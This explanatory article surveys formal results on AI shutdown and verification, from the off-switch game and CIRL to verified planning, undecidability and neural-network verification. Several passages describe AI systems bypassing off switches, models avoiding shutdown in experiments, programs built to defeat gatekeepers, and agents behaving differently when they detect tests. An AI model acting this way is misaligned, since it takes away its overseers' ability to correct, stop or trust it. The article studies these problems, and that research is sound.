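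Nobody seems to have published a Lean or Isabelle version of this proof, though it would be short. If p x is the probability the AI assigns to each of finitely many possible cases x, the main step is `∑ x, p x * U x ≤ ∑ x, p x * max (U x) 0`. This inequality is easy to prove in Lean, but none of its terms represents a human or a switch. Reading it as a result about shutdown requires assuming that the human knows U and never makes mistakes, and that the AI wants what the human wants.

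### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is. The human then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

$$0.9(1-e) - 0.1\times 2e = 0.9 - 1.1e.$$

This is more than 0.7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. An AI that expects more mistakes than that will bypass the switch because it judges that this is better for the human. Sometimes that is the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

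They also consider a human who follows the Boltzmann model and so makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β now measures noise instead of reliability. In the example, deferring is worth about 0.79 if β is 0.5, so the AI defers, and about 0.63 if β is 1, so the AI acts.

The AI tolerates fewer human mistakes as it becomes more confident. If it gives the bad case probability p, deferring is better only if e is below 2p/(1 + p). At p = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain of U has a reason to act without asking unless the human is perfectly rational. The incentive to accept shutdown is therefore weakest when the AI is most confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

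*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs about U and to error rates that differ for good and bad actions. The formula in its proof gives 0.9 − 1.1e for the example, but the paper prints two incorrect statements that a proof assistant would have rejected. The theorem uses the probability that the human rightly stops a bad action where it should use the probability that the human wrongly allows one, so it gives deferring to a perfect human a value of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The condition for when acting beats deferring requires the sum of two terms to be positive, but neither term can ever be positive, so it implies that the AI should always defer, even to a human who is always wrong.

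### Wrong beliefs and wrong rewards

The AI judges whether to defer by its own beliefs, so a mistake in those beliefs can remove its incentive to defer. Suppose the AI is certain that U is 1, although the true probabilities are still 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for −2. If the human errs 1 percent of the time, the AI values deferring at 0.99 and acting at 1, so it acts. Under the true probabilities, deferring is worth 0.889 to the human and acting is worth 0.7.

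*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a wrong reward model can do the same. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework for machines like Russell's, which start out uncertain about what people want. In Carey's game, the AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky option's true value and recommends an action. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the AI value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50.

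An AI with the sign error takes the risky option whatever the human recommends, because both of its possible values, 2 and 54, are better than 1. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5 percent of the time, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected value of the game. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value for the human is negative. Offering the AI a chance to shut down before the loss does not help, because the faulty AI assigns shutting down a value of 0. It is uncertain about its reward and learns from the human's instructions, as the off-switch argument requires, but it never considers that the sign might be wrong.

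Carey tries several repairs:

- **Hard-coded shutdown.** The AI must obey an order to shut down. The human recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown if the AI heads for the risky one. The game is then worth 1 in the 90 percent of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 overall. But if the AI can find a route to the risky option that avoids the shutdown order, the loss returns.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The AI shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the game is worth 0.
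- **A reward equal to what the AI would have gained by continuing.** The AI is then indifferent, so any small benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, rather than on that of a whole prior and reward model. Proof assistants have small kernels for a similar reason. However, verifying the module's code would not show that the AI cannot bypass it, and in Carey's game an alternative route is enough to bring back the loss.

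The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* agrees that the off-switch proof holds only under its assumptions. It also notes that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that Carey's result did not lead people to abandon the framework.

### Paying the AI to defer

In the off-switch game, the AI defers to humans because it is uncertain about their preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead rewards deference directly and gives the AI five separate utilities. An AI is corrigible if it shuts down when asked, does not prevent shutdown, does not cause its own shutdown, makes sure that any agents it creates also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

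| Utility | Value |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, between −1 and 0 |
| U₅, task | Usefulness, between −B and B |

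The AI maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart to imitate a lexicographic order. If B is 1 and the low-impact penalty is always either 0 or −1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting is then worth at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if the AI lies, has a high impact and gets the worst task result. Acting without approval is worth at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so in a single round the AI always waits.

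This argument doesn't depend on what the AI believes about the task or the human, so the AI waits even if it is confident or thinks the human makes many mistakes. The drawback is that the car would also wait for the toddler. The result also assumes much of what it concludes, because the designer has to reward waiting and get the reward right. A sign error in U₁, like the one in Carey's game, would produce an AI that never waits.

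The proof is on paper, and there seems to be no machine-checked version. Formalising it would make some of its assumptions explicit. For example, the step for low impact assumes that the AI can always find a truthful message that brings the penalty to zero. Such a message may not exist if the human approves an action that changes one of the measures.

Nayebi's positive result also needs the designer to make it impossible for the AI to tamper with its reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward can make an AI corrigible in every environment that lets it shut down, replace its own reward or reach catastrophes that its reward favours. Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid this problem, but the weighted sum is itself a single reward, and the tampering part of the proof works for any reward that the AI can replace with a sufficiently high constant.

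Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee good results. In one of Nayebi's examples, the AI always waits for approval, but the human approves every request, even one for an action worth −2 when shutting down is worth −1. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the AI off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is worth at least zero on average.

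### Many rounds

Nayebi extends the result to T rounds, in which the AI's learned utilities and its planning may both contain errors. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the AI ever acts without approval, lies or causes a high-impact change. The bound is the total error multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights and by the sum of 1/γᵗ over the rounds, where γ is the discount factor (the AI values a reward t rounds ahead at γᵗ times its full value).

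For the proof to work, the immediate gain from avoiding a mistake must outweigh any effect on later rounds. Nayebi calculates that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3 when the low-impact penalty is 0 or −1, and suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger. But the conditions as printed require γ to be below 1/9. The gain from avoiding a high-impact change is less than α₄. Later rewards can change by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with α₅ multiplied by B), and that sum is more than 4α₄. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1.

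An AI with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead, because it values a reward three rounds away at less than 1/700 of its full value. The limit on failures grows quickly with the number of rounds, since each round adds a term more than nine times as large as the last. Over ten rounds the second factor exceeds 400 million, so the limit is uninformative unless the errors are extremely small.

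One step of the proof also doesn't follow as written. Correcting a mistake brings a gain only if the mistake happens, so the proof multiplies the gain by the probability of the mistake, P. It then subtracts the possible later loss in full, but continues as if that loss had also been multiplied by P. The step is easy to repair, since later rounds change only if the mistake happens, but a proof assistant would have rejected it.

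The theorem's other two guarantees are weak:

- **Loss of control.** A meter runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Provided the AI makes none of the mistakes above, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). Since λ is at most 1, this limit is never below 0.6, and over 100 rounds it is at least 0.995.
- **Benefit to people.** The limit on errors is positive only if the AI's worst expected task utility exceeds B, which is the highest possible utility. If the two are equal, the AI must make no errors at all.

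Nayebi's AI can also create other agents, but the theorem assumes that they inherit its five utilities. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine whether corrigibility carries over from one agent to several.

If attackers can rewrite the AI, inheritance can no longer be assumed, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide for every possible AI whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi states that a randomised test can efficiently check an AI over a limited number of steps and reveal only whether it is safe, not private data or the model's internals. But an AI counts as safe only if its probability of a violation is exactly zero, and sampling cannot establish that. If an AI misbehaves on only one value of a random 100-bit input, a million test runs would almost certainly miss the violation.

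### Which shutdowns matter

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a pen-and-paper proof that, under six assumptions, any agent that prefers staying on will try to stop a human from pressing its off button, and any agent that prefers being off will try to get the button pressed. For example, suppose a human will press the button with probability 0.5 if the AI leaves it alone, and the AI can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. If the AI values staying on at 1 and being off at 0, its expected value is 0.9 if it lowers the probability, 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it raises the probability.

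Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the theorem but asks whether it shows that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. People who argue that AI could cause one often need to answer the objection that someone would simply switch it off. An AI that resists shutdown while solving maths problems is of little concern here. The relevant question is whether it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

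Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's agents have not been asked to shut down. A request can change what an agent prefers, as when a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than drop it comes to prefer dropping it because its owner says so. For an AI, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An AI that cares about people's preferences may also value complying with the request. It would then violate Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

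This argument resembles the off-switch game's, so it has the same weakness. Carey's faulty AI also learns from the human's instruction, but a sign error makes it value the bad outcome. Thorstad replies that an AI can fall short of full alignment and still be far from willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems a fair criticism of what the theorem shows, but it does not prove that an AI would comply.

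Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Suppose a trained agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can return to indefinitely. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the states it can return to means that shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. Both functions fit the training data equally well, because the agent never visited these states in training. When there are many such states, the reward functions under which shutting down is not best greatly outnumber those under which it is.

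The theorem's conclusion that resistance is likely depends on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce every reward function that fits the data. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one.

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but Thorstad thinks this evidence has limited bearing on catastrophes. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. No harm depended on the outcome. In a separate experiment, telling three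 leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

Designs that prevent resistance can also make an AI achieve less. One proposal, which Thornley helped develop, is to train an AI to have no preference between courses of events of different lengths, so that it has no reason to prolong its own operation. This makes its preferences incomplete. Suppose the AI can collect 1 coin before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and then collect 100. The trained AI aims for an equal chance of each length, so it collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. Yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the designers compare its results only with the best possible results for the same length. Thorstad reports that the designers are aware of this difference. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely resistance would otherwise be, which none of these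 theorems establishes.

### Verified planning

Machine-checked proofs are more common for agents that plan. A Markov decision process models step-by-step choice using states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ as before.

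Suppose a machine can do a careful job worth 1 each day, or a rushed job worth 2 that breaks the machine half the time. A broken machine earns nothing from then on, and γ is 0.9. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts by guessing that every state is worth 0 and repeatedly improves the guess:

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_n(s')\bigr)$$

Here T is the probability of the next state and R is the reward.

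| Round | Careful job | Rushed job | New value of a working machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.61 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 3.62 | 4.25 |
| Limit | 10 | 6.5 | 10 |

The algorithm favours rushing in the first two rounds because its estimates cover only the next day or two. From the third round it favours care. It converges because each round reduces the largest difference between the estimates and the true values by at least 10 percent.

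In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) proved in Coq that value iteration converges to the best value. They also verified policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They defined a small game in which a turtle moves around a grid to collect stars and avoid red squares, but sometimes goes the wrong way. They proved that this game meets their definition of a Markov decision process, which is a useful check that the definition can be satisfied.

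*Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) proves that every finite Markov decision process with discounting has an optimal policy, and that value iteration and policy iteration are correct. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) also verified executable programs, which solved planning problems with millions of transitions. They fixed a mistake in a textbook proof for one variant of value iteration, and found that a fast unverified program could do almost all the computation if a verified one did the last step.

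Schäffeler and Abdulaziz defined a policy's value from the probabilities of whole sequences of states and actions. This is closer to the textbook meaning than the convenient formula that earlier formalisations used as their definition, and they proved the two equivalent. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) extends this work to processes whose states have several components. Unverified software does one difficult calculation, and a verified program checks the answer.

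All these theorems take the reward as an input, so they prove that a policy is best for a given reward but don't prove that the reward is right. If somebody mistakenly enters a reward of 5 a day for a broken machine, the broken state is worth 50. A verified program will then correctly return the policy of rushing until the machine breaks.

The same applies to the transition probabilities. One could model the off-switch game as a Markov decision process with an extra action, asking the human. If the human's answer depends on U, asking is worth 0.9 and the verified program chooses to ask. If the modeller instead models the human as a source of random interruptions unrelated to U, asking is worth 0.63 and the program chooses to act, with the same proof of correctness.

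These algorithms also need the complete list of states, probabilities and rewards. Reinforcement learning is for situations where an agent has to discover these by trial and error. A proof about value iteration therefore doesn't apply directly to a large neural network trained that way, even if the designers chose the right reward.

### Agents that require proof from their successors

An AI that can modify itself faces a different kind of planning problem, which is whether to let another program take over. One might require it to accept a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is safe. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on this idea in HOL4, a proof assistant related to Isabelle/HOL.

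The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose the AI and its successor use the same formal system, and the successor will act only when it has proved the act safe. To approve the successor, the AI needs to prove that if the system proves an act safe, the act is safe. Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove this about a particular act only if it can already prove that the act is safe. The AI would therefore need to prove the safety of the successor's acts in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a more capable successor. It could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

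Fallenstein and Kumar avoided the problem by assuming that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that standard set theory cannot prove its existence. This let them build a model of HOL's logic inside HOL and derive that whatever is provable is true. With an endless hierarchy of such assumptions, they could extend the method to systems that replace themselves. The result was a logical tool for reasoning about such agents, which nobody seems to have used in a practical AI system.

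More recent work uses Löb's theorem, which also prevents an AI from trusting its successor, to study programs that read each other's code before playing a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When it plays against a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do.

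*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a Lean library by Berns that covers these agents. The paper adds its own Lean formalisation of programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, as real programs must. This formalisation adds no axioms of its own. Some outcomes remain unknown because they depend on the open problem of whether a formal system can prove, within a length limit, that a false sentence has no proof within the same limit.

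Two other 2026 papers, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, deal with self-improvement more directly. Both come with Lean projects that contain no unfinished proofs and no project-specific axioms, but neither project covers every result in its paper. The first project omits, among other things, the links between its formal statements and ordinary models of computation. It includes a list of what Lean has and has not checked, with a warning that successful compilation does not prove the unchecked parts.

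## What can be proved about a given program or trained model

The author of a theorem about an agent chooses the agent's preferences, but a company about to release an AI has a particular program or trained network and wants to know whether it will ever do something it must not do. No single method can answer this correctly for every program. People do prove that particular programs will never do certain things, and in 2026 an AI proved this kind of property for more than a hundred software libraries. Whether anyone could prove that a system respects human preferences depends largely on whether someone can state that property formally.

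### A gatekeeper and a safe

Suppose an AI writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses this setting to explain why the gatekeeper cannot always be right. The AI submits a program with two steps:

1. Run another program, M.
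2. If M ever finishes, open the safe.

This program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes. A gatekeeper that was always right could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can solve it for every program. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied it to its own code, then ran forever if the method predicted that it would finish and finished otherwise.

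By Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply the theorem to alignment in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They represent human values as a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output for a given input. No program can decide, for every possible AI, whether the judge would approve all of its outputs.

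A program can be hard to verify even if it does not refer to itself. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It keeps the safe closed forever exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. When Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, it checked every even number up to about two million without opening the safe. A similar program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, opened the safe after about a thousand steps.

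But the theorem is about methods that work for all programs. We can easily prove that a program that prints "tea" and stops will never open the safe.

### Building in the proof

Melo and colleagues argue that developers can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem because they choose which AI to build. Developers could start from a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way would be proven to have the property, so developers wouldn't need a checker for arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues also want the system to be guaranteed to halt, because a judge cannot evaluate the output of a program that never finishes.

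An ordinary neural network always halts because it does a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. In principle, one could run it on every possible input and have the judge check each output. But an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter outputs as the system runs. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default answer that the judge approves.

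The proof that this works is very short. Let M be the network, J the judge and d the default answer for each input. In Lean-style notation, the theorem is

`(∀ i, J i (d i)) → ∀ i, J i (if J i (M i) then M i else d i)`

The system returns the network's output if the judge J approves it, and otherwise returns a default that J approves by assumption. The theorem holds for any network, even one that always gives harmful answers, so it proves nothing about the network. The guarantee depends entirely on J, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main difficulty.

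A judge that checks outputs one at a time is also a weak safeguard for an agent that acts many times, because each of fifty emails might pass although together they give away a secret. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that an agent that calls a language model in a loop may never halt, even if every call does. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into one of a few final states, perhaps 32, so that specialists can study each one. They would limit the running time to about 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take a machine that does a billion billion steps a second about two weeks. They stress that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable in principle but does not make the system aligned.

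Some safety proofs do not require a program to halt. A traffic-light controller should run forever, and engineers can prove that it never shows green in both directions by showing that it starts in a safe state and that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. Similarly, Nayebi's test of corrigibility is decidable because it covers a limited number of steps.

### What a rulebook must leave out

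Some 2026 papers argue that the limits go further. Pérez-Acle lets the gatekeeper keep a rulebook instead of judging every program. The rulebook can be any length, but each approval or rejection needs finite evidence that a machine can check, such as a Lean proof. Pérez-Acle considers three rules.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? | Reason |
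|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe. | Yes | No | Running the program long enough reveals any violation, but a program that has behaved so far may open the safe at the next step. |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds. | No | No | Two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that seems to have stopped may only be slow. |
| Eventually answer every customer. | No | No | A customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer, and there is always another customer. |

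A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and takes an unsafe action if it finds any. Such evidence would mean that the rulebook had approved an unsafe program, so none exists, and the program searches forever without taking the action. Its code is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. The same argument applies to a gatekeeper that accepts any program with a Lean proof of safety. If Lean's logic is sound, there is a safe program that this gatekeeper will never accept.

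If programs may run for at most T steps, every rule becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program for T steps and check whether it breaks the rule. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of its verdict. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the one that ran each program for the full time was ever right.

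Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30 percent and a 32-step test about 0.2 percent. A 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. This is encouraging for a gatekeeper that checks careless programs, but it is not evidence about programs from an AI that is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

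A verifier can also reject everything it cannot prove safe. Linux has such a verifier for eBPF programs, which users load into the operating system's core, and it rejects some harmless programs as a result. The verifier itself must be correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers working with Claude models found a new bug in the Linux verifier.

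### Does self-modification make proof impossible?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion, that no AI can be both truly general and certifiably safe over time. Part of the argument, made in direct reply to Melo and colleagues, is that checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle but may take far too long, as with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Checking a property across all finite systems is impossible, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. That is correct, but Melo and colleagues proposed building particular systems with proofs, not checking all finite systems.

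Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some ways an AI can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next change will keep it safe. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

An undecidability theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every program, but not a proof about one particular program. Suppose a program must answer every question with a number other than 100, and each modification adds 1 to all its answers. A program that always answers 99 obeys the rule now and breaks it after one modification, so this kind of modification meets the theorem's conditions. No algorithm can therefore predict, for every program, whether modification will lead it to break the rule. But a program that starts by answering 101 to everything will then answer 102, 103, and so on. Its behaviour never stops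 changing, yet the proof that it never answers 100 takes one line.

A designer could use such exceptions by accepting only modifications that come with a proof of safety. This would block some safe modifications, and Löb's theorem complicates it, but neither problem makes the approach impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because a weak supervisor sees only part of what the other AI does and a strong one would itself need a supervisor. The first point treats a weak supervisor as a tester, who observes behaviour on finitely many inputs. It is a good argument against relying on tests, but a proof assistant works on a program's code and can cover infinitely many inputs with a finite proof.

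### Agents that pass the same tests

With a trained network, people mostly do rely on tests, because the code consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states formally what a tester can learn from behaviour alone. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester sees behaviour in only finitely many situations.
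- The AI's behaviour can depend on clues that it is being tested.
- Among the possible AIs, there are two that behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

No test result can then distinguish those two AIs. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. For example, tests that offer only safe options cannot distinguish an exact copy of the human from the AI that values ruin at 10.

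The theorem's practical importance depends on how often training produces such AIs. Santos-Grueiro gives a hypothetical example of an agent that must cross a grid with deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the real ones do. The agent takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a shortcut through the lava otherwise, so it passes every test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation. It behaved differently when the same signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model, but not that they do so by accident.

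The paper also gives a useful bound. Let I measure how much the AI's observations reveal about whether it is in a test (in nats, the natural unit of information). For any kind of response, the difference between its frequency in tests and in real use is at most

$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

If I is 0.02, the difference is at most 20 percentage points, and if I is zero, there is no difference. More realistic tests therefore leave less room for deception. However, the bound is about averages, so an AI could do something disastrous on one request in ten million without noticeably changing these frequencies.

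### A driving test for values

A tester can learn more from a few answers by assuming more about the agent. Under the vNM axioms, a handful of indifference probabilities determines how an agent ranks every lottery. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to robots in *Value Alignment Verification*. Their method, which they compare to a driving test, is meant to show with a short set of questions whether any robot shares a person's values.

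They assume that the human's reward is a weighted sum of features that the human and the robot both recognise. One of their examples is a grid in which a robot walks to a goal over land or through water. The human's reward is −1 per land square and −50 per water square. Let the robot's weights be a for land and b for water, and ignore the reward for reaching the goal, which is the same for every route.

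| Question | Human's answer | Condition on the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A dry route with 3 land squares, or one with 5? | 3 squares | 3a > 5a, so a < 0 |
| A dry detour of 10 extra land squares, or one water square? | The detour | 10a > b |

Each answer limits the acceptable weights to one side of a line through zero. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the region on one side is called a half-space. The acceptable weights lie where all the half-spaces overlap.

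A robot with weights of −2 and −30 passes, although its weights differ from the human's. One with weights of −1 and −3 fails the second question because it would rather get wet than walk ten more squares. A robot that gives both features a weight of 0 doesn't care where it walks, and it also fails because the conditions are strict inequalities.

If no dry route in the grid is more than ten squares longer than a wet one, these two questions are enough to determine every choice. Water is worse than a ten-square detour, so it is also worse than any shorter one. The same questions would not be enough in a grid with detours of 40 squares, because a robot with weights of −1 and −12 would pass the test and then go through the water to avoid the longer walk.

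Brown and colleagues give a general way to find the questions. For each state s, they compare a best action a with each worse action b. Φ(s, a) is the expected total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows the human's best policy, with later steps discounted. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

$$w'\cdot\bigl(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\bigr) > 0$$

for every such comparison. Many of the conditions follow from others, and a standard algorithm removes the redundant ones. Brown and colleagues prove that any rational robot whose weights meet the remaining conditions will act optimally for the human in that environment. The tester can ask for the weights directly or work them out from other answers, and can also use questions about which of two routes the robot prefers.

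The method worked well in simple settings. In a version of the island grid, two questions about routes were enough for a proof. Across random grids, tests based on weights or route preferences classified every robot correctly, while tests based only on the robot's actions made some mistakes. Brown and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulator with a simulated human, where the best tests were 100 percent accurate and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72 percent.

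The proof assumes that the robot always maximises its reward, that its reward uses the same features as the human's, and that its answers reflect the reward it acts on. A tester who can only watch what the robot does cannot be certain, because the robot might choose at random and do something else next time. Santos-Grueiro's agent breaks the assumption about answers, since it behaves differently in tests than outside them. A language model also has no agreed list of features, and its stated preferences can change with the wording of a question.

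Brown and colleagues also prove that two environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward, if the tester can design the two and see the robot's entire policy in each. The environments covered can differ in which actions are available and where those actions lead. But an entire policy is a lot of information, and the result still requires the robot to be rational.

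### Proofs about trained networks

Neural network verification uses a network's weights to prove that a property holds for every input in some region. It doesn't assume that the network is rational. A typical property is that an image classifier labels a picture of a 7 correctly even if someone changes every pixel by up to a small amount.

For example, many networks use the function relu(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a small network takes a number x between 0 and 2 and returns relu(x) − relu(x − 1), and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 2, but this bound is too high to prove the property. Splitting the inputs at 1 gives a lower bound. For x from 0 to 1, the second term is 0, so the output is x, which is at most 1. For x from 1 to 2, the output is x − (x − 1),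 which is exactly 1. The property therefore holds for all inputs.

Real verifiers also combine bounds with splitting into cases. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could need up to 2³⁰⁰, but good bounds make most of the splits unnecessary.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of these tools. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 relu units each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Difficulty depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network, so a large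 network may be manageable if the region is small enough. Each tool ran on one machine and had at most six hours to complete each benchmark.

Verifiers can be wrong. In the contest, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Rounding is one source of error, because many tools analyse networks as if they used exact numbers, while the networks actually run on rounded ones. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so a proof that the property held and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule for accepting counterexamples, but they acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer does its arithmetic.

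In a small enough setting, these tools could in principle address preferences. The competition's newest specification language can describe two runs of the same network in one property. Suppose a network scores lotteries over the cure and tea, and the AI chooses the lottery with the higher score. Each lottery is then a single number, the chance c of a cure. For the human in the running example, the definition of respecting human preferences over safe options, `RespectsSafe`, reduces to

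$$c > c' \;\Rightarrow\; N(c) > N(c'),$$

where N is the network's score. This property has a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, so it has the right form for a verifier, although in practice one would require a small gap between c and c′ to allow for rounding.

Because a language model takes in and returns text, stating the same property about one would require specifying which texts describe which lotteries, which replies count as preferring one lottery to another, and what the human prefers in each case. Nobody has a formula for any of these. If a second network supplied them, the proof would show only that the two networks agree, not that the second is right. Proving the usual property, robustness to small changes, doesn't help much either. An image of a 7 still looks like a 7 after every pixel changes slightly, but changing "now" to "not" can reverse the meaning of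 a sentence.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. According to Melo and colleagues, their proposal is to build AI from components with proven safety properties, along with provable contracts and hardware that enforces them. In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, set out a more general framework, guaranteed-safe AI, with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

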